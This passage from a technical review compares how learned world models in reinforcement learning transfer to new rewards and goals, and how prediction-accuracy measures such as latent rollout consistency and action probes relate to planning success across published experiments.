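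Tamassia and colleagues then froze the dynamics model and trained a new policy and value network inside it, using the new reward. This combines two of the reuse tests, since both the policy and the reward change. The supervised models needed only the new reward formula. DreamerV3 cannot take a formula, so the researchers replaced the rewards in its recorded experience with those of the new task and trained new reward and continuation networks on that data. They did the same for the unsupervised models. In a second version of the DreamerV3 test, they let the whole world model change.

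The fully supervised models adapted almost immediately in all five environments. The partially supervised models had difficulty only in the large MiniWorld, and the unsupervised models adapted in four of the five environments. DreamerV3 adapted only in the small MiniGrid, and only when its world model was free to change.

In the large MiniWorld, planning with the fully supervised models had failed on every hard task, yet new policies trained inside those models did well. The models must have contained enough information about the route, but the short search could not use it. If Tamassia and colleagues had tested the models by planning alone, they could have blamed the models for failures caused by the weak planner.

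The comparison with DreamerV3 is harder to interpret because several things differed. The supervised models were trained with labels that DreamerV3 did not have, and those labels were a strong training signal in themselves. The supervised models still learned well when Tamassia and colleagues stopped the image-reconstruction loss from shaping the latent state, while DreamerV3 failed badly without it. DreamerV3 had also failed to learn the original task reliably in Sokoban and the large MiniGrid, so its failures there after the reward changed may have come from poor training rather than from the change. Giving DreamerV3 the same labels, without forcing the reward to depend on them, would separate the effect of the labels from that of the formula.

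The unsupervised models make a fairer comparison because they had no labels either. They too had failed to learn the original task in Sokoban and the large MiniGrid, but they adapted to the new task in four environments overall, which must include at least one of these two. A model that fails on the old task can therefore still be useful for a new one. Tamassia and colleagues attribute the adaptation to the structure of the reward predictor.

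### Missing symbols and symbols with the wrong meaning

Changing the reward can fail even when the dynamics model predicts every transition correctly. In a purely neural model, the latent state may record the robot's position perfectly, but nobody knows which combination of numbers represents "column 1, row 5". The user therefore can't write the new reward in terms of those numbers, and the old reward network still rewards the old goal. The failure is in the connection between the model and its new task, so it isn't evidence against the dynamics model.

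Training a new reward network on relabelled experience repairs this connection. DreamerV3 still usually failed with such a network, so the missing connection cannot fully explain its results.

Named properties solve the problem only for rewards that depend on those properties. If the named properties are the robot's coordinates, the user can move the goal to any tile but cannot reward the robot for facing north. The latent state may well contain the robot's direction, but the reward formula can use only the coordinates.

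A model can also represent the new reward but attach it to the wrong state. Suppose the robot's room has 25 tiles and training rewards only the dock. Predicting that reward only requires the model to assign the dock's coordinates to the dock and to no other tile. The model can swap the coordinates of any other tiles without mispredicting the reward. There are 24!, or about 6 × 10²³, ways to assign the remaining 24 pairs of coordinates to the other 24 tiles, and only one is right. If the model has swapped the top-left and bottom-left corners and the user moves the goal to the top-left, a policy trained in the model will go to the bottom-left.

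Researchers in neurosymbolic AI, which combines neural networks with explicit rules, call this a *reasoning shortcut*. *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* (Marconato, Vergari and colleagues, 2023) uses the term for a system that achieves high accuracy using concepts that lack their intended meaning. The modules that Subramanian and colleagues studied had a similar fault, but in a reasoning shortcut the rules are fixed and correct, and only the concepts are wrong.

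*Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) gives an example with addition, in which a network can swap the digits 1 and 2 and still satisfy every rule it was trained on. A small invented version shows how. A network sees pairs of handwritten digits from 0 to 3 and must give each digit a different number. It learns only from the sums of three pairs:

- 0 + 0 = 0
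- 0 + 3 = 3
- 1 + 2 = 3

The first sum fixes the meaning of 0, and the second then fixes 3. The third is correct whether the network reads the digits 1 and 2 correctly or swaps them. If it learns to swap them, it will make no errors in training but will answer 4 when asked to add 1 and 1.

*Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* traces such errors to symmetries in the rules. In this example, exchanging 1 and 2 leaves all three equations true. A new task reveals the error only if it breaks the symmetry, so the sum 1 + 1 would reveal it but 2 + 1 would not. Similarly, the robot with the exchanged corners would pass a test with a goal in the middle of the room. Success with one new goal is therefore evidence about the symbols for that goal, but little evidence about the other symbols.

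More training on the same task will not remove a shortcut. Marconato and Teso (2023), in *Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning Shortcuts*, link shortcuts to the optima of the training loss, so the wrong reading can minimize the loss as well as the right one does. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (2025), an introduction to the subject, also treats shortcuts as optimal but unintended remappings of concepts.

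Marconato and Teso also discuss the limits of two remedies, making the network reconstruct its input and giving it the correct labels for some concepts. In the digit example, a decoder that receives the swapped numbers could learn to draw a 1 whenever it receives a 2. In Tamassia and colleagues' model, the decoder draws images from the latent state, not the symbols, so good images are no evidence that the symbols are right. Labels work better, since a single labelled image of a 1 rules out the swap if the network must give each digit a different number. But if only a few tiles in a room are labelled, the network could still swap the coordinates of the others.

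The choice of labelled states limits how far the results with partial supervision generalise. Tamassia and colleagues labelled the centre of every room, including the one that later held the new goal. In Sokoban, they labelled states in which all the boxes stood on training or test targets. The new reward was new to the agent, but the model had already learned from these labels what the relevant symbols meant. Tamassia and colleagues expect partial supervision to support only tasks whose relevant states have labels.

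Partial labels can also cause errors, because a model that receives labels only at the four centres may learn to assign a centre's coordinates to every tile. When the goal moves to one of those centres, the model will predict rewards where there are none, and the new policy will learn to go to those places. To discourage this, Tamassia and colleagues added a term to the training loss that penalises the model for being too certain about its symbols.

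## Planning toward new goals with a frozen world model

Tamassia and colleagues gave their agents each new task as a reward formula. A user can instead show the desired result, for example with a picture of the robot at its charging dock. A planner then searches a frozen world model for actions that lead to that result, without a reward function, a value function or a new policy.

### How the planner works

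Zhou, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *DINO-WM*, used a standard procedure for this:

1. The encoder turns the current image and the goal image into latent states z₀ and z_g.
2. The planner draws many random sequences of actions.
3. For each sequence, the dynamics model predicts the latent state after the first action, uses that prediction to predict the next one, and continues to the final state ẑ_T.
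4. The planner gives each sequence a cost, ‖ẑ_T − z_g‖², the squared distance between the predicted end and the goal.
5. The planner keeps the cheapest sequences, draws new ones that resemble them, and repeats steps 3 and 4. This search is the *cross-entropy method*.
6. The robot carries out some or all of the best sequence, takes a new image and starts again.

No weights change, so the test is zero-shot. Sobal, Zhang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Learning from Reward-Free Offline Data* that a different kind of task needs only a different cost function. For example, reversing the sign of the cost makes the agent avoid a state instead of seeking it.

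The procedure tests the encoder, the dynamics model and the distance together. If the dock is just behind a wall, a picture of the robot on the near side looks almost the same as a picture of it at the dock, so the two latent states may be close together. If they are, and the planner searches only a few moves ahead, it will drive the robot to the wall and leave it there, even though the encoder recorded the position correctly and the model predicted every move. Success also requires that the search find a working sequence and that the predicted latent states stay consistent with those the encoder would produce.

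DINO-WM uses DINOv2, a vision network pretrained on a large collection of images, as its encoder. Zhou and colleagues kept the encoder frozen and trained only the dynamics model, on recorded trajectories without rewards. They tested the system in six simulated environments, including mazes, block pushing and rope handling. On the hardest tasks, they report an average improvement of 45% over earlier work. They note that a model trained on recordings is independent of any particular task only "given sufficient coverage in the dataset", and conjecture that pretrained visual features reduce the need for this coverage.

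### Goals stated in words

*Grounded World Model* (Li, Feng and colleagues, 2026) replaces the goal image with a written instruction, because a goal image is hard to obtain before anyone has done the task. It starts from a network built to find videos that match a description and keeps the network's encoder and *readout* frozen. The encoder turns a video clip into a latent state, and the readout turns clips and sentences into vectors that lie close together when the sentence describes the clip.

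Li and colleagues trained only a dynamics model, using recorded video and actions with no language labels. The model takes the current image and a candidate movement, and predicts how the encoder would represent the resulting video. A renderer converts the movement into pictures of the robot alone on a black background at five future moments. The planner chooses the movement whose predicted result best matches the instruction.

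The main test, WISER, uses a simulated table with four cubes and three printed pictures. Each instruction names a cube and a picture to put it on, which gives 12 tasks per scene and 288 across 24 scenes. The test scenes have new pictures, cube colours and descriptions, but the 12 arm motions are the same as in training. Every 20 steps, the planner picks one of 12 recorded motions, so choosing at random would succeed about 8% of the time.

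Li and colleagues also changed what the planner scored, which helps to separate the components.

| What the planner scored | Success on training tasks | Success on test tasks |
|---|---|---|
| The dynamics model's prediction | 92% | 87% |
| The encoding of the true future video | 90% | 93% |
| The encoding of the candidate movement, with no prediction | 8% | 9% |
| A video from another learned model, then encoded | 15% | 17% |

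With true futures in place of predicted ones, the encoder and scoring method reached 93% success on the test tasks, so errors in the dynamics model lowered success by only about six percentage points. Without any prediction, success fell to chance, so the planner needs the dynamics model's predictions. The video generator in the last row was trained on the same demonstrations. Its videos looked plausible but did not follow the commanded movements, so the planner could hardly distinguish the candidates.

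Li and colleagues compared their system with ten *vision-language-action models*, networks that turn images and instructions directly into robot actions. After training on the same demonstrations, these models averaged 90% on the training tasks and 22% on the test tasks, where the best reached 47%. Li and colleagues' system scored 87% on the test tasks, but part of its lead comes from splitting each instruction into a picking step and a placing step. With undivided instructions, it scored 73%. The same split lowered the best competitor's score from 47% to 30%.

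For more realistic scenes, Li and colleagues trained a new dynamics model on about 75,000 real robot episodes and 35,000 simulated ones, with no data from the test tasks. In a realistic simulation, their system completed all 70 trials across 14 instructions, such as "pick up the fruit". A planner that relies on a large vision-language model completed 66, and V-JEPA 2-AC, a world model that takes goals as images, completed 25. Li and colleagues chose the camera view after inspecting two, and their system completed 65 trials from the other view. On a real arm with new objects and viewpoints, it completed 55 of 60 picks and placements, and the vision-language planner completed 52.

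The scores make the dynamics model's role in these trials look larger than it was. A separate network proposed grasps, a motion planner turned them into collision-free movements, and the world model chose which object to pick up. The choice of grasp then depended on the grasp network's confidence.

A pushing test needed better predictions from the model. The planner searched freely for where a sliding fingertip should end its movement to push a named cube. It moved that cube at least 3 centimetres in 153 of 300 trials and never moved another cube. The model could evidently tell the right cube from the others, but it predicted the contact well enough for a successful push only about half the time.

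### Familiar states and actions in new combinations

WISER tested new descriptions with familiar motions, whereas *AnyGoal* (Nam, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) tested new motions built from familiar states and actions. The researchers trained models on recordings of experts doing one task, then gave the planner goals that required different behaviour in the same environment.

There are four base tasks:

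- **TwoRoom:** an agent moves through a gap between two rooms.
- **Push-T:** an agent pushes a T-shaped block into a target position.
- **Insert-Peg:** an arm puts a peg into a slot.
- **Cube:** a robot picks up a cube and moves it.

Four of the eight variants need only movement through free space. In TR-Route, the agent follows a bent route instead of heading for the gap. In Avoid-T, it moves to a corner without touching the block. In Avoid-Peg, the arm moves around the target box without touching the peg, and in Cube-Hop, the gripper moves between points without the cube.

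The other four tasks require contact. The goal is to turn the block the opposite way on its target in Stack-T, move the block away from the target in Push-T Antigoal, take the peg out in Extract-Peg, and grip the cube by opposite edges in Cube-Diagonal.

Nam and colleagues checked each factor separately, such as the agent's position, the block's angle or the action. Its values had to fall within the range of the training data, not be unusually far from the average, and lie where training examples were reasonably dense. All eight variants passed. A separate test of all factors together estimated how much each variant overlapped with the combinations in the training data.

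They evaluated five world models. LeWorldModel (LeWM), the Sensorimotor World Model (SMWM) and DINO-WM predict latent states from images. DriftWorld predicts the images themselves, and IRASim predicts a compressed form of them. SMWM also learns to infer the action between two successive latent states, like the inverse model in Zhang and colleagues' dynamics module. Three other predictors received the true positions and angles from the simulator, so the image encoder could not be the cause if they failed.

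Each goal was a state 25 steps ahead in a recorded episode. The planner tested 300 sequences in each of 30 rounds, or 9,000 in all. It then carried out all 25 steps of the resulting sequence before replanning, and had at most two attempts. The table gives the percentage of successful episodes, and its last column gives the range for the three true-state predictors.

| Task | LeWM | SMWM | DINO-WM | DriftWorld | IRASim | True state |
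|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TwoRoom (base) | 89 | 100 | 100 | 90 | 76 | 99–100 |
| TR-Route (free space) | 81 | 100 | 100 | 73 | 62 | 100 |
| Push-T (base) | 85 | 85 | 74 | 43 | 5 | 89–93 |
| Avoid-T (free space) | 27 | 85 | 11 | 0 | 0 | 99–100 |
| Stack-T (contact) | 46 | 32 | 41 | 19 | 4 | 54–71 |
| Push-T Antigoal (contact) | 57 | 51 | 42 | 14 | 5 | 76–81 |
| Insert-Peg (base) | 27 | 70 | 35 | 63 | 2 | 71–74 |
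| Avoid-Peg (free space) | 28 | 74 | 37 | 69 | 35 | 81–92 |
| Extract-Peg (contact) | 6 | 24 | 11 | 19 | 9 | 17–25 |
| Cube (base) | 31 | 73 | 60 | 31 | 11 | 21–30 |
| Cube-Hop (free space) | 7 | 75 | 89 | 49 | 6 | 58–95 |
| Cube-Diagonal (contact) | 27 | 52 | 55 | 35 | 7 | 11–19 |

Nearly every score fell on the contact tasks, including those of the predictors given the true state. A faulty image encoder therefore cannot be the whole explanation.

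On the free-space tasks, the true-state predictors did about as well as on the base task or better, while some world models did much worse. In Avoid-T, LeWM fell from 85% to 27% and DINO-WM from 74% to 11%. Nam and colleagues point out that familiar positions in new combinations can produce images unlike any in the training data, which an encoder may encode incorrectly. DINO-WM's result suggests that a pre-trained encoder does not always prevent this, contrary to what Zhou and colleagues hoped. On Cube-Hop, however, DINO-WM improved from 60% to 89%.

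The Cube results also show that the planner's distance matters. Four of the five world models did better on both Cube and Cube-Diagonal than any predictor with the true state, although LeWM and DriftWorld were only just ahead on Cube. For the true-state predictors, the distance included the cube's orientation and the gripper's speed, which did not count towards success, so the planner may have rejected sequences that would have succeeded. Nam and colleagues conclude more generally that complete information about the state may not be arranged in a way that suits the planner.

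### Errors in the predictions

Nam and colleagues also measured how well the models predicted the recorded episodes. The table shows each model's error in predicting five steps ahead on the variant, divided by the same error on the base task. A value of 1 means the two errors are equal.

| Variant | Five world models | Three true-state predictors |
|---|---|---|
| TR-Route (free space) | 0.01–1.08 | 0.01–1.03 |
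| Avoid-T (free space) | 0.71–1.59 | 1.19–1.32 |
| Avoid-Peg (free space) | 1.01–6.83 | 0.08–1.45 |
| Cube-Hop (free space) | 1.19–84 | 0.06–30 |
| Stack-T (contact) | 1.36–8.01 | 70–476 |
| Push-T Antigoal (contact) | 1.09–4.79 | 13–52 |
| Extract-Peg (contact) | 1.09–4.43 | 3.55–54 |
| Cube-Diagonal (contact) | 0.97–5.83 | 0.58–1,026 |

With the true state, errors usually grew much more on contact tasks than in free space. The largest ratios exaggerate the difference because some errors on the base tasks were tiny. On Cube-Diagonal, two predictors' errors rose about a thousandfold while the third's fell. But the third's error had started about a thousand times larger than the others, and all three ended between roughly 0.03 and 0.05.

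Larger errors did not always lead to worse plans. SMWM's error on Cube-Hop was 84 times its error on Cube, but its success rate was 75% on Cube-Hop and 73% on Cube. Nam and colleagues explain that the planner needs to find only one sequence that reaches the goal, and in free space many sequences do. Contact tasks leave less room for error because the robot must touch the object in the right way.

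Small errors did not guarantee good plans either. On Avoid-T, LeWM's error rose by only 42%, but its success rate fell by more than two thirds. The error measures predictions for the recorded actions, but the planner also compares thousands of other action sequences. If the model wrongly predicts that one of them reaches the goal, the planner may choose it.

### How a model can learn the expert's behaviour instead

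Nam and colleagues propose a way in which a model can fit expert recordings without learning what actions do. Let π(a | s) be the probability that the expert takes action a in state s, and let T(s′ | s, a) be the true probability that s′ follows. The recordings then show these transitions on average:

T^π(s′ | s) = Σₐ T(s′ | s, a) π(a | s).

For continuous actions, an integral replaces the sum. The left-hand side no longer includes the action. A model can learn this average and ignore the action it receives, losing little accuracy wherever the expert nearly always takes the same action.

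Suppose the expert always drives east from a certain tile. A model that predicts "one tile east" for every action there makes no errors on the recordings. But when a planner tries "north" in this model, the simulated robot still goes east. MuZero's larger errors on unlikely actions are a milder form of the same problem.

*On the Capability Separation Between World-Model Policy Learning and Imitated World-Action Models* (2026) proves that a predictor which ignores the candidate action cannot eliminate its error on questions about particular actions. For example, if "north" and "east" lead to different tiles and a test asks about each equally often, the best such predictor gives each tile a probability of ½. Its average error, measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence, is one bit per question. A model that uses the action can have an error of zero.

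Expert data do not always cause this collapse. The true-state predictors learned from the same Push-T recordings and succeeded in at least 99% of Avoid-T episodes. SMWM, which learned from images, kept its 85% success rate. Its extra loss makes its latent states retain information about the action, which may have helped. But SMWM also received one past image while the other world models received three, so the comparison with LeWM does not isolate the effect of the loss.

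Nam and colleagues also describe a condition under which a model should handle new combinations well. If the robot's next tile depends only on its current tile and its action, a model that has learned this rule can ignore the colour of a lamp in the room. It can then predict the next tile under a new lamp colour if it has seen that tile and action together before. When the robot pushes a box, the result also depends on the box's position and angle and on where the robot touches it, so the model must have seen more inputs together. This fits the better results in free space, although Nam and colleagues do not claim that expert recordings are enough for a model to find the right rules.

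### Measuring sensitivity to actions

To look for signs of the collapse, Nam and colleagues held the state fixed and changed the action. For a recorded state s and action a, they measured

S(s) = average of ‖φ(s, a) − φ(s, a′)‖ over a fixed set of other actions a′,

where φ is the model's internal vector for the prediction. In TwoRoom and Push-T, the set was a grid of nine movements. The measurements came from LeWM's architecture.

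In all four environments, the model was less sensitive to actions in states where the goal strongly restricted the expert's behaviour. In Push-T, for example, the expert heads for the block before pushing it, and the model responded less to a changed action in states where this habit was strong. The averaged transition would predict this pattern.

Nam and colleagues note that the test does not prove the model's predictions are wrong. Some actions have little effect, such as moves towards a wall the robot is already touching. The model could also respond strongly to an action but predict a change in the wrong direction. Comparing each predicted change with the true change in the simulator would show whether the weak and strong responses are correct. Because expert behaviour varies with position, a link between that behaviour and low sensitivity cannot show that the expert's habits caused it.

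Other evidence shows that LeWM does not ignore actions altogether. In *ACTUS How Uncertain Is My Action?*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) secretly altered the commands that reached the agent, for example by rotating every movement. They then used the frozen model to predict what the agent would see under different possible alterations, and chose the alteration whose prediction best matched what the agent saw. Correcting the commands accordingly raised success on Push-T from 65.0% to 86.2%, and on Cube from 37.8% to 43.2%. This could not work if the model's predictions were the same for every action, so if LeWM has collapsed into predicting the expert's behaviour, it has done so only in part.

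### Better predictions and worse plans in TwoRoom

TwoRoom helps separate these explanations because only the agent's position changes. All positions on the new routes were familiar, so the images were too. When predicting 25 steps ahead, all five world models made smaller errors on TR-Route than on the base task. LeWM's error fell by 6% and DriftWorld's by about 99%.

Planning nevertheless got worse for three of the five world models. DriftWorld's success rate fell from 90% to 73%, IRASim's from 76% to 62% and LeWM's from 89% to 81%. SMWM, DINO-WM and two of the three true-state predictors stayed at 100%, and the third predictor rose from 99.3% to 100%, so the planner could reach the goals.

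Nam and colleagues suggest that the learned latent space can distort differences between states that matter for planning. As an invented example, suppose that neighbouring tiles in one part of a room are 1 unit apart in latent space. A prediction with an error of 0.4 is still closest to the right tile. In another part of the room, the encoder places neighbouring tiles only 0.2 units apart. An error of 0.3 is smaller, but it can place the robot more than a tile away from its true position. A planner will do worse in the second part even though the measured error is lower there.

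This explanation fits models that plan in a learned latent space, such as LeWM. DriftWorld predicts images directly, and its planner compares pixels. An image of a small agent can differ from the goal image by the same number of pixels whether the agent is near the goal or far away, so pixel distance may give the planner little guidance. Nam and colleagues did not test this separately.

### Why the studies disagree

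WISER and AnyGoal tested different kinds of novelty. In WISER, the system had to match new words and pictures to one of 12 motions it had already seen. Its planner could choose only those motions, which kept the dynamics model close to its training data, much as MuZero's prior does. AnyGoal's planner could try almost any sequence, including many that no expert would have produced.

The training datasets also differed in how well the state predicted the action. In each WISER training scene, the demonstrator moved every cube to every picture, so the arm left similar starting positions in 12 different ways, and a model that ignored the action could not have predicted where the arm would go. In Push-T, the expert heads for the block from almost everywhere, so the agent's position is a good predictor of its next move.

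Sobal and colleagues varied the recordings while keeping the task and the amount of data the same. Their agent had to travel between two rooms through a door. Planning in a latent dynamics model succeeded in 79.6% of trials with good recordings, but in 34.4% when none of the recorded trajectories passed through the door. Success rates for four methods that trained policies to reach goals fell from 86–96% to 8–26%.

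A fifth method, HILP, scored 100% with both sets of recordings. It has no dynamics model. It learns a latent space in which distance reflects the number of steps between two states, and a policy for moving in any direction through that space. On this task, a good distance measure helped more than a dynamics model. But when Sobal and colleagues tested new maze layouts, only planning with the dynamics model solved the task.

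Varied demonstrations alone are not enough either. The video generator in WISER learned from the same 12 motions and still failed to follow commands. Li and colleagues also trained a version of their own model that received each movement as numbers instead of pictures of the robot. It succeeded on 74% of training tasks but only 24% of test tasks. The five world models in AnyGoal also received actions as numbers, so the form of the action may explain some of the difference between the studies.

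Contact probably accounts for more of it. WISER's pick-and-place tasks involve contact, but only in motions the robot had already performed, and the real robot relied on separate grasping and motion-planning software. The pushing test is the closest to AnyGoal's contact tasks, and its success rate was 51%, even with much more, and more varied, training data. The tasks and success criteria differ too much to compare the percentages directly.

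None of this explains why DINO-WM scored 11% on one free-space variant and 89% on another, or why SMWM held up on all four. Neither study varied the data, the planner and the form of the action separately. In AnyGoal, limiting the planner to recorded motions that include a correct one would show how much of the failure comes from searching among unfamiliar actions. Adding random actions to the training recordings without changing their total size would show how much comes from the expert's habits.

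## Checking transfer results against direct measurements of a model's predictions

A planner's success depends on its search and distance measure as well as on its world model. An experimenter can test the world model alone by giving it a recorded sequence of actions and comparing its predictions with what happened. The two kinds of result can disagree, because some agents earn high rewards with models that predict badly, and some models predict well but are of little use to a planner.

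### Two conditions for a faithful model

Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026), in *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, call a world model *faithful* if it meets two conditions. Let f(s, a) be the state that follows action a in state s, and let f̂ be the learned dynamics model. Let r(s) be the latent state that the encoder produces from observations of s. These form a square:

| | Before action a | After action a |
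|---|---|---|
| Environment | s | f(s, a) |
| Latent space | r(s) | r(f(s, a)) and f̂(r(s), a) |

Two routes lead from the top left to the bottom right. Going right and then down, the robot drives east and the encoder encodes the view from the new tile. Going down and then right, the encoder encodes the view from the old tile and the dynamics model predicts the effect of driving east. *Dynamics equivariance* requires both routes to end at the same latent state, for every state and action:

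f̂(r(s), a) = r(f(s, a)).

The other condition, *state sufficiency*, requires the encoder to map different real states to different latent states, which preserves all information about the state. Neither condition involves a reward or a policy, so a faithful model could support any task that depends only on the state.

### Latent rollout consistency

To measure equivariance over many steps, Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider encode the start of an episode and let the model predict H steps ahead from its own outputs, using the recorded actions. Their score, *latent rollout consistency* (LRC), compares the predicted latent states with those the encoder infers from the real observations. Combining all the coordinates of the latent state gives

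LRC(H) = 1 − Σₑ‖zₑ − ẑₑ‖² / Σₑ‖zₑ − z̄‖².

Here zₑ is the encoder's latent state at step H of episode e, ẑₑ is the model's prediction of zₑ, and z̄ is the average of zₑ over all episodes. A perfect model scores 100%, and a model that always predicts the average scores 0%. For example, suppose the latent state is a single number that is 1, 2 and 3 at step H in three episodes, and the model predicts 1, 2 and 2. The squared errors add up to 1 and the squared distances from the average add up to 2, so the score is 50%.

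A model can get a high score by encoding very little. Suppose the lamp in the robot's room changes colour between episodes but never during one. An encoder that keeps only the colour makes every latent state trivial to predict, so LRC is 100% even though the model has no information about where the robot is. In the extreme case, called *collapse*, the encoder gives every observation the same latent state, so equivariance holds exactly even though the model is useless.

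*When Low Prediction Error Misleads Planning* (Min, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares normal LeWM models with versions whose latent states collapsed because they were trained without the loss that keeps those states spread out. The collapsed versions' prediction error was more than 10,000 times smaller, but their planning success was 2% instead of 92% on Push-T and 48% instead of 74% on Cube. The number of test episodes varied between models, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

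Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider therefore also test whether they can recover the state. They freeze the world model and train a small network, called a *probe*, to estimate each physical quantity from the latent state. Accurate decoding supports state sufficiency but doesn't prove it, since a probe can be accurate on average and still confuse a few states.

### High rewards with poor predictions

The study covers DreamerV3, TD-MPC2 and LeWM in three simulated tasks. In Pendulum, the agent swings up a pole by turning its pivot. In CartPole, it swings up the pole by moving a cart. In Reacher, it moves the tip of a two-link arm to a target. Three to six numbers describe the whole state in each task. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider trained every model on the true states and, separately, on images, with four random seeds for each combination. They measured LRC on 1,000 episodes of 100 random moves.

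DreamerV3 and TD-MPC2 earned high rewards even when their predictions were inaccurate after a few steps. Training on images made the predictions worse, and over longer horizons they became little better than assuming that nothing changes.

*world2vec* (Schmidt, Gonzalez Laiz and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar comparison of models that all learned from images. The paper adds its own model, also called world2vec, which trains on predictions many steps ahead and needs no reward. The table gives each model's LRC one second ahead, averaged over the three tasks, and its reward in each task, out of 1,000.

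| Model | LRC | Pendulum | Reacher | CartPole |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3 | 52.3% | 668 | 792 | 899 |
| TD-MPC2 | 15.5% | 911 | 744 | 894 |
| LeWM | 0.0% | 5 | 69 | 171 |
| world2vec | 97.7% | 826 | 895 | 232 |

TD-MPC2 did well on all three tasks with a low LRC, while world2vec had the highest LRC and failed on CartPole. Decoding matters because a high LRC doesn't guarantee that a probe can recover the true state. On CartPole, a second version of world2vec had an LRC of 88.9%, but a probe could explain only 38.9% of the variation in the true state.

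The random moves may put DreamerV3 and TD-MPC2 at a disadvantage, because these agents learn from data that their own policies collect. In tests of MuZero, He and colleagues found that its model was least accurate for unfamiliar actions. But unfamiliar actions cannot fully explain the low scores. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider measured an LRC of 97.4% after ten random moves when TD-MPC2 learned CartPole from true states, compared with 29.6% when it learned from images.

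### Missing velocities

The probes recovered positions well. In most cases, their error was 0–7% of the error of a control probe trained on shuffled labels. For velocities, it was 3–22% of the control's error, and consistently larger for models trained on images. A single image does not show velocity, so the encoder has to infer it from several.

Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider tested this explanation on CartPole by giving the encoder the true velocities along with the images. The model still had to predict all later velocities. After ten steps, TD-MPC2's LRC rose from 29.6% to 80.8% and LeWM's from 96.7% to 99.6%, but DreamerV3's did not improve. The next table compares models given the true state with models given one image and the true velocities.

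| Model and input | LRC, 10 steps | LRC, 30 steps | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| TD-MPC2, state | 97.4% | 83.4% | 878 |
| TD-MPC2, image and velocities | 79.5% | 5.0% | 865 |
| LeWM, state | 100.0% | 99.9% | 757 |
| LeWM, image and velocities | 99.3% | 94.4% | 195 |

TD-MPC2 lost almost all its accuracy at 30 steps and hardly any reward. LeWM remained accurate but lost most of its reward.

In another experiment, Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider passed the true CartPole state through a fixed network that scrambles the numbers but loses no information. LeWM solved the task when this network had one layer, but failed when it had two or three. An encoder can therefore receive all the information it needs, including velocity, and still not learn a latent state that supports good predictions.

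### Controllers trained with the model and planners added later

DreamerV3 and TD-MPC2 train a policy and a value network together with the world model. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider suggest that these networks may contain predictive information of their own, which would let them compensate for errors in the dynamics model. LeWM learns without a reward or a policy, and the experimenter adds a planner after training. The planner has not adapted to the model's errors, so it can succeed only if the model's predictions are good enough.

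Accurate predictions over a short horizon are not sufficient for successful planning. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider explain LeWM's reward of 195 by noting that swinging up the pole takes longer than 30 steps. They also trained a network to decode LeWM's predicted latent states into physical states, and measured the distance to the goal using those physical states, because planning by latent distance earned less reward.

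Their account of the jointly trained agents remains a hypothesis, because they did not replace the controllers, as a new-policy test would.

### Three simulated corruptions

Low LRC can also occur with high reward when no controller is compensating. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider showed this on CartPole. Their planner used the true simulator as its model so that they could add known kinds of error. They added random noise to either the simulator's transitions or the encoder. In two of the three conditions, they also scrambled the observations without losing information.

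| Corruption | Decoding of the state | LRC and reward |
|---|---|---|
| Noisy transitions, plain states | Perfect | Both fall together |
| Noisy transitions, scrambled states | Poor with a linear probe, perfect with a nonlinear one | Both fall together |
| Noisy encoder, exact transitions | Stays high | LRC collapses, but reward can stay high |

Decoding does not detect noisy transitions, because the encoder is intact and only the predictions are wrong. A linear probe can also indicate a fault where there is none, because it does badly on scrambled states even without noise.

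A noisy encoder starts the simulated rollout from a slightly wrong state, and the error grows even though the transitions are exact. The planner takes only the first action of each plan before it observes the cart again, so it may never act on the later, less accurate predictions. TD-MPC2 also replans, and similar small encoding errors could partly explain its low LRC from images. A low LRC alone therefore does not show that the dynamics model is at fault.

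### Whether transitions reveal the action

A planner has to tell the effects of different actions apart. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *ATM* that many latent world models fail at this. Sometimes different actions produce latent changes that are hard to distinguish. In other cases the model's predictions distinguish the actions, but in a way that doesn't match reality. For example, because the model receives the action as an input, it could copy "east" into a spare coordinate of its prediction. Anyone could then read the action from the prediction, but not from the encoding of the real next observation.

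Their test, the *Action-Consistency Transfer Matrix* (ATM), uses a frozen world model and two probes that infer the action from a pair of successive latent states. One probe learns from real pairs, in which the encoder supplies both states. The other learns from pairs in which the model predicts the second state. Chen and colleagues then test each probe on both kinds of pair, which gives four errors:

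| Probe learns from | Error on real pairs | Error on predicted pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Real pairs | Low if real changes reveal the action | Low if the model's predictions show actions in the same way |
| Predicted pairs | High if the model uses a code of its own | Low if predictions reveal the action |

The lowest mean squared error any probe can reach is the average variance that remains in the action once the pair is known. If two actions have the same effect, such as two ways of pushing against a wall, no probe can tell them apart. Chen and colleagues point out that this does not make the model defective.

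They compared the test with planning success on OGBench-Cube, where a simulated arm moves a cube. They chose this task because success on TwoRoom and Push-T was already close to the maximum. The ordinary prediction loss had a rank correlation of 0.498 with success. The real-pair probe's error on real pairs had a correlation of 0.813, and including the mismatch between real and predicted pairs raised the correlation only to 0.824.

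They also trained LeWM with extra losses that make the action easier to recover from real pairs, predicted pairs or both. The errors in this table are multiplied by 100 and come from new probes, each tested on the same kind of pair it was trained on.

| Extra loss on | Error, real pairs | Error, predicted pairs | Planning success on OGBench-Cube |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 36.65 | 37 | 74% |
| Real pairs | 15.87 | 15 | 84% |
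| Predicted pairs | 33.77 | 11 | 78% |
| Both | 15.40 | 9 | 84% |

Making actions readable in the predictions alone helped less than making them readable in real transitions, but this difference does not appear on the easier tasks. On Push-T, the loss on predicted pairs and the loss on real pairs each raised success from 96% to 100%. On TwoRoom, they raised it from 87% to 94% and 92%, respectively, although the error on real pairs barely changed with either loss. The best support for the diagnosis therefore comes from one task.

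Chen and colleagues also used the test to predict which of two models would plan better. On OGBench-Cube, it was right for 82.84% of model pairs, and for 98.81% of pairs whose success rates differed by more than five percentage points. They had fitted the weight of the mismatch term on the same group of models, so these figures may overstate the test's accuracy on new models. When they kept that weight and compared LeWM models with DINO-WM models, accuracy fell to 68.54%.

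### Whether faithfulness demands too much

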